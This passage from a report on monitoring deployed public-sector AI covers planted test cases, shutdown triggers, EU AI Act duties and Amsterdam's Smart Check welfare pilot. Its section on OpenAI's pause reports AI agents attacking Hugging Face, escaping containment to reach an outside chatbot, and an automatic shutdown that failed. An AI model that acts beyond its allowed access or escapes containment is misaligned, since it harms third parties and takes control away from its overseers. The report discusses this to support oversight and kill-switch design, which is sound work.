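A more reliable method would be to choose measures from published plans and ask for proof that each was carried out. Canada's 22 assessments are few enough to check in full. Each has up to 41 mitigation questions, which makes at most about 900 answers, and probably fewer because the government has added questions over the years. For each "yes", a researcher could ask for the test result, the training record or the log. Departments might refuse, as Tao's experience suggests, so an auditor with a legal right to the files could do this more easily.

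Such a check would measure how many promises departments kept, but not whether inspections make them keep more. To find that out, a government could choose half of its municipalities at random, tell them to expect an inspector six months after launch, and then inspect every municipality. If the municipalities that expected a visit had 80% of their measures in place and the others had 50%, that would be good evidence that expecting an inspection makes a difference. The inspectors would also need to record what happened to applicants, because a municipality could have every measure in place while payments still arrived six weeks late.

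## Checking over time that measures still work

Even if an inspector found every measure in the welfare office's plan in place, the office would still have to find out whether the measures had helped applicants. A measure is effective to the extent that it prevents harm that would have happened without it. Suppose that in the year after caseworkers start reviewing flags, wrongful delay falls from 9,000 weeks to 6,000 and applications fall from 20,000 to 16,000. With fewer applications, the office should have expected only 7,200 weeks of delay without any review, so the review prevented 1,200 of the 3,000 weeks.

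### Activity and effect

Activity is the work that goes into a measure, such as holding training sessions or sending letters, and it is easier to count than prevented harm. It can also be enough to satisfy the law. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to support their staff's AI literacy without requiring anyone to reach a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that in practice this means documenting training, not certifying individuals as competent, although deployers of high-risk systems face more specific requirements. An office could therefore have a complete training register even though its caseworkers can't spot a wrong flag.

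The table gives an activity indicator and an outcome indicator for each kind of measure.

| | Activity indicator | How it can mislead | Outcome indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Share of flags that a caseworker reviewed | A one-second approval counts as a review | Weeks of payment withheld from applicants later cleared | It also falls if investigators wrongly confirm more flags |
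| Transparency | Letters sent on time | Applicants may not understand them | Share of wrongly flagged applicants whose payments restart within two weeks | It also rises if the office hires more investigators |
| Accountability | Outside reviews completed | Managers may ignore the findings | Share of faults from one review that remain at the next | A careless reviewer finds fewer remaining faults |

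The office needs both activity and outcome indicators. If delays don't fall, the activity figures help it work out whether caseworkers skipped the reviews or did them without noticing the errors. It should also have someone re-examine a few files in which investigators confirmed an error, because the main outcome figure depends on the investigators' accuracy.

### Comparisons, samples and surveys

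The office's trial of its new letter gives a clear comparison because applicants are chosen at random to receive it. A before-and-after comparison is easier to run but can't separate the measure's effect from that of other changes, such as a different number of applications or a new benefit rule.

A compromise is to introduce the measure in stages. If the office had four branches, it could start the caseworker review in one branch each quarter, in random order, and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. Suppose the average wrongful delay falls from 6 weeks to 4.5 in branches with the review and from 6 to 5.5 in the others. The review then probably explains about one week of the improvement, and something else explains the other half week. Every branch eventually gets the measure, which staff and applicants may find fairer than a permanent comparison group. With only four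 branches, though, one new manager could distort the result.

These comparisons can miss errors in the 18,000 applications that the tool never flags. If caseworkers read a random 300 of them and find 6 with errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, or 360 applications a year, though the true number could plausibly be from about 170 to 770. The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

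Payment records also can't show whether someone borrowed money or skipped meals. The office could ask, but people who have lost their homes are hard to reach, and others may worry that an honest answer will affect their claim. Suppose it writes to 400 wrongly flagged applicants, 100 reply and 20 of those missed a rent payment. That is 20% of the replies, but the share among all 400 could be from 5% to 80%. Phoning 60 randomly chosen applicants until most have answered would probably give a better estimate than writing to another 400.

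### Planted cases with known answers

When the office plants fictitious applications in the caseworkers' queue, it already knows which flags are wrong, so it doesn't have to wait for an investigation or trust its result.

Suppose caseworkers clear 6 of 20 planted wrong flags, or 30%. With so few cases, chance could move that rate a lot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. This range is calculated so that it would contain the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. Applied to the 1,500 real wrong flags a year, it means caseworkers would clear between 180 and 810. Each cleared applicant waits one week instead of six, so the review could be preventing between 900 and 4,050 weeks of delay a year.

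If they clear 72 of 240, the rate is still 30%, but the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. That corresponds to between 1,800 and 2,700 weeks prevented. For a sample this large, a simple formula gives the margin on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 240) = 0.058, or about 6 percentage points

The range narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so 12 times as many cases make it only about three and a half times narrower. The formula is too crude for 20 cases, so the 12% to 54% range comes from an exact calculation.

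The office would need samples of this size to notice a decline. If the number of cases caseworkers cleared out of 240 fell from 72 to 60 the following year, chance could easily explain it, but it probably couldn't explain a fall to 48. These calculations treat the cases as independent. If one caseworker reviewed most of them, the result would mainly reflect that person's work, so the office should spread them across the team.

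Adding 80 correct flags would give the test the real mix of three wrong flags to one correct one. At 20 minutes each, the 320 cases would take 107 hours a year.

The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't harm individuals or the overseers' performance. For the welfare office, that would mean several precautions:

- Use invented applicants. The office must never leave a flag it knows to be wrong on a real person's file to see whether anyone notices.
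- Pay for the extra 107 hours, so that real applicants don't wait longer while caseworkers review invented ones.
- Give each invented applicant a working phone number that reaches the test team, because a good caseworker may call to ask for a payslip.
- Block payments and letters for these cases, and remove them before they reach investigators, the office's statistics or the data used to retrain the tool.
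- Tell caseworkers that tests take place, but not when, and use the results to improve the review instead of punishing individuals.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. If the test team writes files with obvious mistakes, caseworkers will seem better at catching errors than they are. The team could base the invented files on the patterns in last year's wrong flags, changing enough details that nobody could recognise an applicant.

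### Why measures decay

A measure that works at launch can stop working even if nobody changes it. For example, if the provider updates the model, the new version may make mistakes that caseworkers have not learned to recognise. The EDPS checklist recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure after every update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

The mix of applicants can change while the model stays the same. If the number of applicants with irregular earnings rose from 4,000 to 6,000 while total applications and each group's rate of wrong flags stayed the same, wrong flags would rise from 1,500 to 1,875 a year. Caseworkers would have less time to review each flag unless the office hired more staff.

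Overseers can also become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and caseworkers may confirm flags more quickly after months of routine. The EDPS checklist suggests rotating overseers between tasks to prevent this. Accountability can fade too, as councillors who questioned every monthly report in the first year may stop reading them in the third, especially after an election has replaced the people who asked for them.

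### Triggers for review, change and shutdown

A trigger is an event or measured value, fixed in advance, that obliges the deployer to review, change or stop the system. The office's plan already has two, to which it could add triggers for smaller problems:

| Response | Trigger | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The provider updates the tool, or monthly flags rise or fall by a quarter | Repeat the planted-case test and recalculate wrong flags for each group |
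| Change | Caseworkers clear fewer than 50 of 240 planted wrong flags | Cut the daily number of flags per caseworker and retest within three months |
| Partial shutdown | Wrongful delay exceeds 75 weeks in a month | Suspend all further payment stops until it has found the cause |
| Shutdown | One group's rate of wrong flags is more than twice the other's in a quarter | Replace the tool's scores with random checks |

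The limit of 50 allows for chance variation, since a drop from 72 to 60 would not trigger it. A stricter limit would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms, which also become more frequent as an office monitors more indicators. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an office would get at least one false alarm in 64% of its checks. Managers who had dealt with several might start to ignore all alarms. It is therefore better to tie shutdowns to a few indicators of serious harm and use the rest to prompt a review.

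Some reviews should happen on a regular schedule. HUDERIA calls for reassessment after changes and incidents, while Canada's directive also requires departments to update their impact assessments and monitor outcomes on a schedule. Scheduled reviews can catch a slow decline that no single event reveals. But an office that checks only every December could miss a fault introduced in January for 11 months.

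### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime.

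Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* sets out providers' duty to report serious incidents to the authority. They generally have 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance with examples and a reporting form (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

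A six-week delay to one benefit payment would probably not count as a serious incident, but unlawful discrimination by ethnic origin could. The office could therefore wrongly delay 1,500 payments a year without having to file a report, so it has good reason to set its own triggers.

These duties start on different dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. As with Article 86, it is unclear whether they apply to welfare tools yet, because no such tool may legally be high-risk so far. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office,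 instead of national authorities, will receive incident reports about some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

There is little settled guidance on how to monitor a system well. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards institute NIST. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Open questions include who should monitor and how often.

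Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the service stays available, how well it works for people, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its large-scale effects on people. An office can use these categories to help find gaps in its own monitoring. For example, a provider's dashboard might cover the tool's accuracy and availability but not whether a family had missed the rent.

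### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice when it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose results people can explain.

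*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the planned safeguards. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned training against automation bias, carried out several impact assessments, including the Dutch FRAIA, and promised close monitoring during the pilot.

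According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a 15-member council that included benefit recipients got the city to drop some variables from its welfare AI, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### The bias tests

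Before the pilot, the city ran the model on recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model and the city's data, gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
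| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, because more of them would have faced a needless investigation. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in their true error rates, reducing one kind of unfairness will increase another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

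The city then reweighted the training data. Past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors counted for less, and those involving people with Western nationalities counted for more. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city hadn't tested for the second gap, which Lighthouse Reports found later.

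The city also measured its own caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

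The extra investigations may have happened because over half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications can produce few wrong flags in each group. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 women and 66 of 800 men, the gap would be about as large as the one observed and could easily be due to chance.

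Sources disagree about whether people kept reviewing applications alongside the model. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare it with. If so, the city had to use older results and could not separate the model's effect from that of a different mix of applicants.

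The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that such a biased result would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. A city research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the ending to the city council's concerns. The data that the city gave Lighthouse Reports don't support that account. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better detection among its advantages.

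Ending the pilot protected applicants from a model that nobody could show was fair, but it returned them to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found biased. The benefit of ending it therefore depends on how caseworkers treat applicants. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases. The city could have continued testing without putting applicants at risk by running the model in the background while caseworkers made the decisions, as it had before the pilot. That would have meant spending more money on a system that the council of benefit recipients rejected in principle.

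### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A trigger is of little use if the system doesn't stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Automated monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

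TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that when an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the alert met this deadline, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours until someone stopped it manually. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the pause that followed was the company's second in less than three months. OpenAI decided not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and made further deliberate attempts to break the system.

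Once a year, on a quiet morning, the welfare office could practise switching off the tool, check that payments continued and measure how long this took. The office would then find out before an emergency whether anyone besides the provider's engineers knew how to turn it off.

### Who should be able to stop a system

The organisation running a system usually benefits from keeping it on. Suppose each of the 500 real errors that the tool finds in a year saves the welfare office €600, for a total of €300,000. A two-month shutdown would cost the office about €50,000, but its accounts don't include the rent that applicants would miss because of wrongful delays if the tool stayed on for those two months. Even honest managers may keep hoping that next month's figures will be better.

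But the deployer also sees problems first and can act fastest. A market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, but it may hear of a fault only months later. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. A government power of this kind could help when a company refuses to stop, but officials would still depend on someone inside the company to report the problem.

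Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and stop a system too readily, because they don't suffer the consequences of a shutdown. In the welfare office, applicants would keep receiving their money while the tool was off. In Canada's employment department, turning off the model that closes unemployment files could bring back a backlog, and people owed money would wait longer. A plan should therefore describe what replaces the system during a shutdown and whom the shutdown would harm.

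One solution is to make it easier to suspend payment stops than to resume them. Any caseworker who suspected a widespread fault could suspend them for two days, without needing permission or risking punishment. The head of payments could extend the suspension, and more than 75 weeks of wrongful delay in a month would trigger a suspension automatically. To resume payment stops, the office would need approval from the city's auditor, whose budget doesn't depend on the tool's savings. The auditor would check that the office had found the cause and tested the repair, and would have to answer within ten working days so that a slow review couldn't prolong the suspension indefinitely.
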